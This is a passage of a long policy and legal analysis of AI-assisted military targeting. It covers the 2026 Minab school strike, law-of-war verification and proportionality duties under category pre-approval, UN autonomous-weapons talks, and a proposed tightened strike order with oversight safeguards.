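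The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, from CNN. Three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. This is hard to reconcile with users expecting warnings from Maven that never came, unless the alerts were in another program or went to other people. If no warning reached the approving officer, the fault lies mainly with the earlier stages, but if one did, somebody went ahead after seeing that the record was old.

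Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), in a record last updated in October, lists at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Torpey gives more than 150 killed, including at least 123 children. Most earlier reports gave higher figures, such as at least 165 in Michigan Public (2026) and at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Some of the confusion may come from the number 168, which sources use differently. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 people killed, while Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people in all.

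The United States has published very little about the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, and by March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to a need to examine failures going back years. By September, officials told Bloomberg, the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon would say only that it was still investigating the incident. Trump first blamed Iran and later said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

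A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". A senior administration official replied that the United States does not target civilians.

Officials have also changed their explanation of technology's role. In March they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon review cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Both explanations can be true, because trusting software with a check it does not perform is a human error.

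### What a final reviewer could have caught

Suppose the officer who gave the final sign-off received the site as one entry on a validated list of IRGC facilities. Evidence that it was a school existed in several places, but the officer could not have accessed all of it.

| Evidence | Could the officer have used it? |
|---|---|
| The age of the record and its imagery | Yes, in seconds, if the screen displayed the dates |
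| A satellite image from December 2025 | Yes, in minutes, with access to current imagery |
| The school's website and its entry on Google Maps | Yes, but only after thinking of looking |
| The analyst's remarks from 2019 | Probably not, since they were in an unconnected system |
| Warnings to re-verify old intelligence | Unclear, because the reports do not name who received them |

The satellite image might have been enough to cast doubt on the target. Amnesty International (2026) found that it shows the walled-off school with people in front of the building. The wall alone would not have proved that the building was a school, but it should have raised the question of why a base would wall off one of its own buildings.

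The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that when targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery or data. This check is supposed to happen before the final review, so a reviewer who sees the word "validated" has some reason to assume it was done. It is useful at that point to ask who last looked at the building, and when.

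Reviewing every target afresh would have taken less time than the pace of the first day suggests. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or 17 hours for a team of ten, though some sites would have taken much longer. The US government also had some influence over when the war began, but military planners may have had reasons for the date that are still secret. Even so, a force about to open a war with a prepared list has more time to decide than the Patriot crew, which had a minute.

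The casualty allowance would probably not have stopped the strike either. If staff believed that the building was purely military, their estimate of civilian casualties left out everyone inside. Staff could then have approved the strike under an allowance of zero, even with more than a hundred children in the classrooms. According to Torpey, nobody from the Pentagon's depleted civilian harm teams reviewed the site before launch.

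In connection with Minab, Air Force Times cites tests in which Maven was worse than human analysts at recognising objects in images. For the school, however, the software used a label that people had entered years before. Better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had applied it to a recent picture of the site.

The final sign-off at Minab fails the replacement test because automatic approval would have led to the same strike. But one known error cannot show how well the officers did overall. They may have rejected other wrong targets that day, and a full investigation could count them.

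### "Humans make decisions"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* also quotes a Pentagon official who said that a human operator had always been in the loop when the department used autonomous capabilities. The official said the operator and the chain of command were responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

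Hegseth's description could be accurate even for Minab. People had let the record go out of date, people had put the site on a list, and presumably a commander approved the attack. But quite possibly none of them decided to attack the building as it stood in 2026, because each relied on a description that somebody else was supposed to have checked. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Officials' assurances that a human decided do not address that question.

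Almost nothing is public about the standing orders behind the decisions. The White House reported that the targets included more than 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry, together less than 40 per cent of the 13,000. It made this count afterwards, so the figures do not show whether any order approved every target of a given type in advance. Maven can list all known missile batteries, which would make such an order easy to carry out, but no commander is known to have issued one.

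The Pentagon has not published a casualty allowance for the campaign or the rank at which officers could approve strikes. The looser rules that Allam's sources described were general policy, and their account does not establish which rules applied to a given strike in Iran. The building hit in Minab was apparently listed as an individual target, so that strike is not evidence of category-level pre-approval. It does suggest that hidden delegation can also happen with individually listed targets, if approval depends entirely on a label that nobody rechecks.

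Commentators have gone further than these facts allow. Hudson argues that a person who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful judgement. That seems right, but nobody has shown that officers in the Iran campaign worked under those conditions, and Hudson acknowledges that the exact role of AI at Minab is undisclosed. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worried that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September gave a similar warning. These predictions about how speed affects review are reasonable, but none is a first-hand account from an operations room.

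On 12 March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and whether it had been used to identify the school. By September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, citing the investigation.

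## Whether the law of war allows approval by category

Additional Protocol I does not mention approval by category. It requires an attacker to make several judgements, and whether an order like the one covering the van is lawful depends on which of them it is meant to settle in advance. Most of these duties are in Article 57, on precautions in attack.

| Duty | Article | What an order can settle for a whole class |
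|---|---|---|
| Attack only lawful targets | 48, 51, 52 | That enemy troops or rocket launchers are lawful targets in general |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | The method and the standard of proof |
| In case of doubt, treat a person or a normally civilian object as civilian | 50(1), 52(3) | How much doubt rules out an attack, but not how much there is about this van |
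| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Outer limits, such as a maximum bomb size |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Disputed |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if new facts make it unlawful | 57(2)(b) | Who watches for new facts, and how to stop the strike |
| Between targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | 57(3) | Very little, because someone has to compare the targets |

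Even the first duty cannot be settled entirely in advance. Under Article 52(2), an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working launcher meets the first condition by its nature. A house where fighters stored weapons last month meets it only if they still use the house or will use it again.

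When the targets are people, the answer can depend on a dispute about who belongs to an armed group. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) holds that a force may attack any member except medical and religious personnel. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only members with a continuous combat function may be attacked on the basis of membership. An order to attack "any member of the northern militia" would therefore be sound on the first view, but on the second it would include cooks and clerks, whom the law protects unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

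### Verification has several stages

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that selecting a target is a process in which people and machines gradually narrow a set of candidates. Verification also consists of several tasks. The attacker has to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the person or object is a lawful target, and confirm that the weapon is about to hit that person or object. Sari calls the last task individuation.

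NATO staff do these tasks at different stages of a planned strike like the one on the warehouse, and the duty is complete only after positive identification just before the attack. A category order settles only the general part of the legal decision, which is that launchers are lawful targets, and leaves the other three tasks still to be done.

In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal also refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. It required that civilians and combatants be distinguished case by case. The same reasoning applies to a kill box or any other engagement envelope.

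Being on an approved list is not enough to make a target lawful either. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require current intelligence and continual reassessment until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a target when the unit moves out. The record of the school in Minab would not meet these requirements even if a board had validated it, because it described the site as it was before the wall went up.

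The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland and Austria argued during the drafting that this could realistically mean only senior commanders, but most states now read it more broadly. Under the British manual, it covers anyone with discretion in how the attack is carried out, which may include a single soldier. It certainly covers the major in the invented order, who can refuse.

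### What a machine may verify

Verification is harder to time when a weapon finds its own targets. The crew of a Harpy can decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets, but cannot confirm that a particular radar is one, because nobody has found it yet. Sari concludes that verification cannot be complete when the crew switches the weapon on, and that the weapon must complete it.

A machine can do more of the targeting than the Harpy does. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, compares its camera images with learned images of a type of target. The pilot normally assigns each bomb a target. According to the manufacturer, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. As with Anduril's Altius drones, a new order could therefore let the weapon choose its target.

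The ICRC rejects this division of labour. It accepts that machines may do technical tasks but insists that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period, will be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

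Sari replies that the user cannot classify an object that nobody has found. If people had to make every legal decision before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far. The objection is convincing for a two-hour search over a town, but less so for a ten-minute search over a patch of sea that a crew has just watched, where the user may know that anything matching the profile is a warship.

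Under Sari's reading, people must still take part in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. So if there was time to look at live video of the van, a major could not justify relying on the match alone under either Sari's reading or the ICRC's.

### Wolf's stages and the precautions for each

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) applies the duty to software that recommends targets to a person. It uses the press reports about Lavender as an illustration, without vouching for them. Wolf accepts that a force can qualify a class of people or objects collectively as lawful targets, and divides the remaining work into stages, each with its own precautions.

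| Stage | Question | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which classes may the force attack? | The same as without software, since people apparently still decide this |
| Choice of method | Should people, software or both sort the candidates? | Use the method that makes fewer errors, if the delay is bearable |
| Choice of features | Which signs show membership, and how many are enough? | Measure the error rate, find better signs, raise the threshold, or add a sign that a person checks |
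| Classification | Does this person or object match? | Correct software faults; give reviewers time, training and reasonable hours |
| Identification and location | Is the person at this place the one on the list? | Test how often the software finds the wrong person, and require a closer match |

Identification and location need separate attention because software can put someone on a list long before anyone knows where to find them, and someone else may be carrying the phone it then tracks, as reportedly happened in Gaza. Wolf argues that the duty to verify has to cover both, since a careless identification could otherwise defeat the purpose of classifying targets carefully.

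Wolf also distinguishes facts that can make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from signs that tend to accompany those facts. Frequently changing phones, for example, may be evidence that a man belongs to an armed group, but it cannot make him a target. If an order relies on such signs, somebody has to establish how reliably they indicate membership.

Raising the threshold spares civilians but misses fighters. In Wolf's illustration, 99 per cent of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. Suppose there are 1,000 fighters. The strict rule selects about 505 people, of whom five are civilians. If a looser rule finds 800 fighters and is right 90 per cent of the time, it selects 889 people, including 89 civilians. Of the 384 people the looser rule adds, 84 are civilians, or 22 per cent, compared with 10 per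 cent of the whole list. The rule on doubt in Article 50(1) applies to each person, so a force cannot answer doubts about someone near the threshold by citing the average accuracy of the whole list.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving errors benefits civilians much more if two in ten selections are wrong than if one in 100 is, and may then justify a longer delay. A force cannot weigh a precaution this way until it has measured its error rate.

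Wolf treats delay as a military disadvantage, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use time pressure it created to excuse a failure to take precautions. The two positions are compatible if the reviewer asks whether the pressure came from the enemy, as the Patriot crew believed, or from the force's own schedule.

### How certain an attacker must be

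States have not agreed on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, the ICRC's commentary calls for more information even if the doubt is slight, while Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not enough by itself, which would rule out the broadest signature that Heller criticised.

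Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one threshold. They propose that an attacker may accept more uncertainty if the target matters more, and express the idea as an inequality:

value of the effect × chance of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it

The chance of achieving the effect depends on whether the force has the right target, whether the weapon kills or destroys it, and whether that produces the wider result the commander wants. The chance of unintended harm depends on whether the force has the wrong target and whether the weapon hits it. The lawyers warn that nobody can measure these values and that commanders should not apply the inequality mechanically.

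It still shows what a fixed threshold assumes. For an attack on a person, the weapon is usually as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels out. Let H be the weight given to wrongly killing a civilian, and E the value of the effect, reduced if the death might not bring it about. The attack then passes only if the certainty of identification is above:

H ÷ (H + E)

The attacker has to be more than 67 per cent sure if H is twice E, and more than 90 per cent sure if H is nine times E. The invented order's threshold of 80 per cent is right only if H is four times E, but the order applies it both to a crew about to fire on a town and to a man guarding an empty store.

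On this approach, an attacker should be more certain before striking a junior fighter than a senior one. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would raise the required certainty even faster as the target's value falls. If the six intelligence officers described Gaza accurately, practice there was the opposite, with a long investigation for a commander and about 20 seconds for a foot soldier. The IDF denies that analysts skipped verification.

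Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, proposes a scheme that suits category orders better than theirs. He would set a standard of certainty for each kind of target, lowest for conventional troops and equipment and higher for civilians who have joined the fighting. Fixed standards are easier to write into an order and to audit. Schmitt and Schauss prefer to weigh each case, but their method gives attackers a reason to exaggerate a target's importance. Doing so would let them justify attacking with more doubt about who the target is and then, under the proportionality rule, causing more civilian deaths around it.

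### Two launchers and one allowance

An allowance of three expected civilian deaths is the same for every target in the category, but the military advantage varies from one target to the next. Suppose one launcher is preparing to fire at a crowded town, and another of the same type has run out of rockets and is retreating with its crew. Destroying the first might save dozens of people, while destroying the second might make little difference that week. Three expected deaths could be acceptable for the first and excessive for the second, though both belong to the approved category.

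Schmitt and Schauss support this reasoning because they judge a target's value by the effect of attacking it, not by its type. An enemy communications centre is worth less if it has a back-up, and an attack on forces fleeing in disorder is usually worth less than one on forces that are fighting. A scale with a higher allowance for higher ranks, such as the one reported in Gaza, reflects differences in value more closely but has the same weakness. A brigade commander with a capable deputy may be worth less as a target than a captain about to lead an assault.

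The allowance also leaves out injuries and damage to civilian objects, which the proportionality rule covers as well as deaths. An estimate of zero deaths therefore does not establish that a force may destroy the only clinic in a district along with the launcher beside it.

Lawyers disagree about how to count a death that may not happen. Suppose an order allows "three expected deaths", there is a 60 per cent chance that a family of five is at home, and a strike would kill everyone there. Schmitt and Schauss would discount the harm by its probability, which gives three deaths and is within the limit. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would count expected harm in full, which gives five. The order should state which method it uses.

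A fixed allowance can therefore decide which officer may approve a strike, but in general it cannot decide whether the strike is proportionate.

### Can a cautious rule do the work in advance?

Defenders of category approval can reply that a commander may judge a whole class of targets at once if the rule is strict enough for the least important target in it and sends unusual cases to someone senior. Sari cites Marco Sassòli, an authority on humanitarian law, who accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, as long as they set the parameters and the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

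If lawyers conclude that even the least useful working launcher would justify one civilian death, and the most dangerous would justify ten, an allowance of one is defensible for all of them, but an allowance of ten is defensible only for the most dangerous. Schmitt and Schauss take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance between harm and advantage, so the proportionality rule also leaves some leeway. A cautious commander who chooses the low figure has to refer more cases upward and loses the chance to strike some launchers while waiting for an answer.

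Sari discusses a stricter version for autonomous weapons, in which the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects. Nobody then has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but the weapon would be of little use in most towns. The alternatives are to refer the decision to a person, which is slow, or to have the weapon assess proportionality itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems.

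The reply holds for launchers in open country under an order that lasts a few hours. But it depends on a person or the system noticing that a case is unusual. A burnt-out launcher may produce a 97 per cent match, and a rule that refers only low scores upward would let it through. The order's list of disqualifying facts therefore has to cover such cases, and the screen has to be able to show them.

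A high allowance for a broad category is much harder to defend in this way. If officers may accept 20 civilian deaths for any junior fighter, the planners must believe that killing even the least useful one, asleep at home, would justify 20 civilian deaths. The IDF does not make this argument. It maintains that commanders assess each strike individually, and its legal position depends on that being true.

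### After the signature

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an attack continues after the final sign-off. Suppose the major approves the van at 3:10 and the pilot sees children climb out of it at 3:14. The strike has to stop, even though every number on the major's screen was within its limit. The order should let the pilot abort without first reaching the major. Some weapons check only a single fact. The Harpy, for example, can detect that a radar has stopped transmitting, but it would not detect a school bus parked beside the radar.

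Article 57(3) is easy to overlook when an officer approves nominations one at a time. If destroying either of two launchers would give a similar advantage, the rule requires the attacker to choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians less. An officer who sees only the first launcher in the queue cannot make that choice. Schmitt and Schauss note that the United States does not accept Article 57(3) as customary law, so an American reviewer might treat the comparison as good practice rather than a legal duty.

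### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the van turns out to belong to a family, and a crew member's old phone was in the glove compartment. Suppose also that nobody had tested the 80 per cent threshold, that the major had access to live video but did not open it, and that the division commander had read reports of two similar mistakes that week and left the order in force.

Whoever wrote the order helped to plan the attack and is responsible for a verification method that nobody had checked. The major decided on the attack and, because the video was available, did less than was feasible to verify the target. If the order had provided no video and only four seconds per case, the major might have done everything feasible in that position, and most of the fault would lie with whoever designed the process.

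Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by their subordinates. Superiors are responsible if they had information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was likely and did not take the feasible steps to stop it. Two reports of families hit in the same way could well be such information. A commander who never received such reports might escape blame, which is a reason to require that reports of mistakes reach the person who can withdraw the order.

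The legal responsibility of the engineer who chose the threshold is less clear, since setting a general figure may not count as planning an attack. A commander can close this gap in responsibility by formally adopting the figure. The draft UN text on autonomous weapons states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but it does not identify who remains responsible.

A breach of these duties is not always a crime. Article 85 reserves the gravest category of breach for wilful acts, including attacks launched knowing that they will cause excessive harm. Each person in the van case may have been careless without that knowledge. The state is still responsible under Article 91 for what its armed forces do.

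Officers may not know what standard applies to them. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion forum, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The commander is accountable under Australian law for a recommendation they cannot fully audit, but published Australian doctrine does not specify what checking would be enough.

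### The UN draft and the campaign for a treaty

A group of government experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its June 2026 text covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their operator. A weapon falls outside this definition when a person chooses the specific target or group of targets, but not when a person only describes a category in advance.

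A drone that hunts for launchers under a category order would therefore be covered, but the system that nominated the van would not, just as it is not an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Some delegations worried that a state could avoid the rules by having a person approve a weapon's proposals without real review. Sari would address this by defining "select" broadly enough to include identification and the other steps that narrow the choice. Even then, the rules would not cover recommendation software with no weapon attached.

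For the weapons it does cover, the draft requires human judgement and control suited to the context, but not constant direct control. It also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must answer for the assessment or must make it. In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Sari argues that only the first reading is workable. Under the second, a commander could not leave any legal part of the membership test to the weapon, however well it performed in trials.

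States did not turn the draft into binding rules. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

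Supporters of new law differ on what it should do. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Geneva result a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, and also wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. The moratorium would apply to the major's screen, because the 84 per cent match was the basis for the strike on the van.

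## Writing and auditing an advance approval so that people keep the decision

Until states agree on new rules, the safety of the people near the van depends largely on how commanders write their orders. Eight safeguards can keep more of the decision with a person. An overseer can check the first three by reading the order before anyone fires, and the other five mostly by watching how a unit uses the order. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes time.

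### Category, expiry and cap

A narrow category with stated exclusions stops officers and software from adding people who merely resemble the target. Just Security recounts that in November 2023, a family fleeing southern Lebanon stopped to load supplies into one of its cars. After they set off again, an Israeli missile hit that car and killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. An order can state that loading a vehicle is not evidence of belonging to an armed group.

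An enemy who learns the exclusions will exploit them. If a passenger in civilian clothes rules out every strike, the militia will make sure its vehicles carry one. Exclusions that the law requires, such as the one for people who are surrendering, should be absolute, but others can send the case to a more senior officer instead of ruling out the strike. An overseer can test the wording by giving two officers the same 20 descriptions and asking each to decide alone which ones fit the category. If they disagree about several, the category is too loose.

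An expiry date forces somebody to review the order. Reviews take staff time, and an order may lapse in the middle of a battle because nobody was free to renew it. Renewal can also become a habit, so the officer who renews should first have to read a list of the last period's strikes, refusals and known errors.

A cumulative cap limits the total harm from strikes that are each within the allowance. It should cover the whole life of the order, because a daily cap resets at midnight. As reports come in, the running total should use known casualties in place of estimates. If six strikes had estimates totalling four civilian casualties, and one of them, estimated at one, is found to have caused five, the total rises to eight. The drawback is that late in the period, a major may have to wait for permission to strike a launcher that would have needed none the day before.

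### Thresholds and doubtful cases

In the earlier example of the rocket trucks, lowering the software's threshold added 120 wrong strikes, far more than the officer prevented. Any change that lets more targets through should therefore need approval from the commander who issued the order. Raising the threshold or switching the software off should not need that approval, because a bad setting would stay in force while people looked for the commander.

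New software versions are harder to judge, because they can score vehicles differently even if the threshold stays at 80 per cent. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same thousand recorded vehicles and show the commander which vehicles qualify only under the new one. This check delays every update, including those that fix errors.

Automatic escalation sends doubtful cases to a higher rank without relying on a tired major to admit doubt. A middling score is one sign of doubt, but a high score can also mislead, since a burnt-out launcher can score 97 per cent. The triggers should therefore include facts that do not depend on the score, such as the age of the latest image or a conflict between sources. A trigger based on the age of the record would have sent the case of the school in Minab for another review.

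Escalation adds to senior officers' workload. If they receive too many cases, they may approve them as mechanically as the major did. An overseer should compare the number of escalated cases with the hours available to review them.

### Logs, review and suspension

If a log records only "approved by major", a reader can't tell who chose the target. The log should separately record the software's proposal, the version and threshold in use, the evidence the officer opened, and the officer's own judgement. The system can capture most of this automatically. Officers need more time to write reasons, and under pressure they will probably start pasting in stock phrases, though an inspector can search for these.

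Planted test cases measure which errors an officer would catch, and reviewing strikes afterwards identifies errors that led to real attacks. A team outside the targeting cell should examine a random sample of strikes, since complaints and news reports will miss unwitnessed deaths. The team needs analysts, drones and sometimes access to the strike site, all of which are scarce in a war. A small sample can also give false reassurance. If the team finds no errors in 30 strikes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

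Finally, grave harm should automatically suspend the order, so that the same fault does not cause more deaths while investigators work. An enemy might try to cause such harm to trigger the suspension. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related danger in a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident and make the United States lose access to bases abroad (Gallego, 2026). The suspension should therefore apply only to the advance approval, so that officers can still approve targets individually.

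### The order rewritten

The invented order that covered the van let majors strike any rocket crew, launcher or store for 72 hours on an 80 per cent match, with up to three expected civilian deaths per strike. A tighter version might read:

> 1. From 18:00 on 3 May until 18:00 on 4 May, duty officers of the rank of major or above may approve strikes on the northern militia's mobile rocket launchers between the river and Highway 4, and on crews while they operate them. Rocket stores, and crew members away from a launcher, need individual approval as planned targets.
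>
> 2. Nobody may attack a burnt-out or abandoned launcher, or a person who is surrendering or unable to fight because of wounds.
>
> 3. The officer must identify the launcher on live video before seeing the system's score. The score must be at least 90 per cent.
>
> 4. The officer must refuse any strike whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying that launcher. Otherwise a major may accept up to one expected civilian casualty, dead or injured, per strike, and up to six in total under this order. Once actual casualties are known, they replace the estimates in the total.
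>
> 5. The system must refer a case to the division commander if the score is from 80 to 89 per cent, there is no live video, sources conflict, an inhabited building is within 100 metres, another officer has refused the target, or the strike would exceed a limit in paragraph 4. A major may refer any other case.
>
> 6. Only the division commander may lower the threshold or install new software. Any duty officer may raise the threshold or stop using the system.
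>
> 7. The log must separate the system's proposal from the evidence the officer opened, the officer's own identification and the reasons for the decision.
>
> 8. A team outside the cell must re-examine one strike in three, chosen at random, and every strike with a reported civilian casualty.
>
> 9. If a strike harms more than three civilians or hits something other than a launcher, this order lapses until the division commander's superior renews it.
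>
> 10. If live video shows a launcher raised to fire, a major may approve a strike without the score in paragraph 3 or a referral under paragraph 5. Paragraphs 2 and 4 still forbid unlawful attacks. The team in paragraph 8 must examine every such strike.

The table shows how some cases would move.

| Case | Loose order | Tight order |
|---|---|---|
| Van at a farm, 84 per cent, mostly phone evidence | Major may sign | Outside the order; needs individual approval |
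| Launcher in an empty field, 96 per cent, live video | Major may sign | Major decides after identifying it on video |
| Launcher beside an inhabited house, 93 per cent | Major may sign if the estimate is three or less | Division commander decides |
| Burnt-out launcher, 97 per cent | Major may sign | No strike |
| Launcher that another major refused an hour ago | Major may sign | Division commander decides |
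| Launcher raised towards a town, 82 per cent | Major may sign | Major decides from the video; the team reviews it afterwards |
| New software that puts 60 more vehicles above the threshold | Nobody has to approve it | Division commander decides |

Suppose the software nominates 40 targets during a six-hour shift. Under the loose order, one major has nine minutes for each. Under the tight order, perhaps 12 drop out because they are stores or people away from a launcher, 14 go to the division commander, and 14 stay with the major, who now has almost 26 minutes for each. At 15 minutes each, the commander's 14 decisions take three and a half hours, so the division needs a deputy with engagement authority who is awake at night.

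### When the delay costs lives

If an aircraft needs ten minutes to reach the target, the major can study the video during the flight without delaying the strike. The time spent on review matters when a weapon is ready and the launcher might fire first.

In an invented example, 94 of 100 nominations are real launchers and six are family vehicles, each carrying four people. An officer's four-minute check of the video catches all six mistakes and saves 24 people. Some launchers fire during the check, and each salvo kills two people in a town. If more than 12 of the 94 fire, the delay leads to more deaths than the check prevents. If the officer catches only three of the six mistakes, that threshold falls to six.

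Paragraph 10 makes an exception for launchers raised to fire because most of them will probably fire in the next four minutes, while parked launchers rarely will. This exception is the weakest part of the order, because a unit in a hurry could start describing every launcher as raised, much as Talon Anvil labelled most of its strikes self-defence. The requirement for live video makes that harder, and a reviewer can count how many strikes use the exception.

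A large war would strain the order much more. If a shift brought 400 nominations in the same proportions, the commander's share would take 35 hours to review. David Deptula, the retired general who had criticised very low casualty limits, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against a competitor like China. He is probably right about this order. But a force fighting warships on open water could drop several of the order's paragraphs, because there are fewer civilians to protect. A force fighting at the same pace through towns has more reason to keep them, and would need more reviewers or have to accept fewer strikes.

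### What American rules require now

American rules of engagement may already contain some of these safeguards, but the rules are classified. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Directive 3000.09 does not treat software that only recommends targets as an autonomous weapon.

Congress has mostly asked for information about the directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy bill, lists the duties Congress has added. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give notice within 30 days when it waives the directive's requirements. A legislator would not learn from any of this that a targeting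 cell had lowered a threshold from 90 to 80.

A separate law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven easily qualifies, but a tool built for a strike cell the size of Talon Anvil would not, even though it could affect who dies just as directly.

### The presidential memorandum and the new doctrine

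On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the memorandum speeds up AI adoption and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. The memorandum's stated aims include both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopting systems that respect the chain of command.

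In a letter, Gallego asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent harm from weapons and from the recommendations of decision-support systems, and which staff would work on civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week later in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The 90 days ended in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, though it could have changed it without an announcement. Meanwhile, it has continued work on the command that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance on next steps came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

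The memorandum orders a rewrite but sets no rule for categories, allowances or thresholds. Targeting doctrine may matter more to the major. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that, under revised doctrine, AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it. If those actions include attacks, the major would be like a Patriot operator in automatic mode, where the launch goes ahead if the operator hesitates. The final sign-off would become an option to object, and the order's category, allowance and threshold would determine which attacks went ahead unless someone objected in time.

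### The bills in Congress

Just Security compared the Senate's military AI bills of May and June 2026 and found that most of them treat human judgement as the main protection but do not specify where in the process it matters most.

| Measure | Where it comes closest to the earlier decisions |
|---|---|
| HALO Act (Adam Schiff) | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; distinguishes human from machine actions |
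| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Kirsten Gillibrand) | Sends uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for more review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Mark Kelly) | Requires the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Chris Coons and Jack Reed) | Sorts systems by the human judgement needed to limit risks to life |
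| AI Guardrails Act (Elissa Slotkin) | Allows a waiver for autonomous weapons only if they err no more often than trained people |

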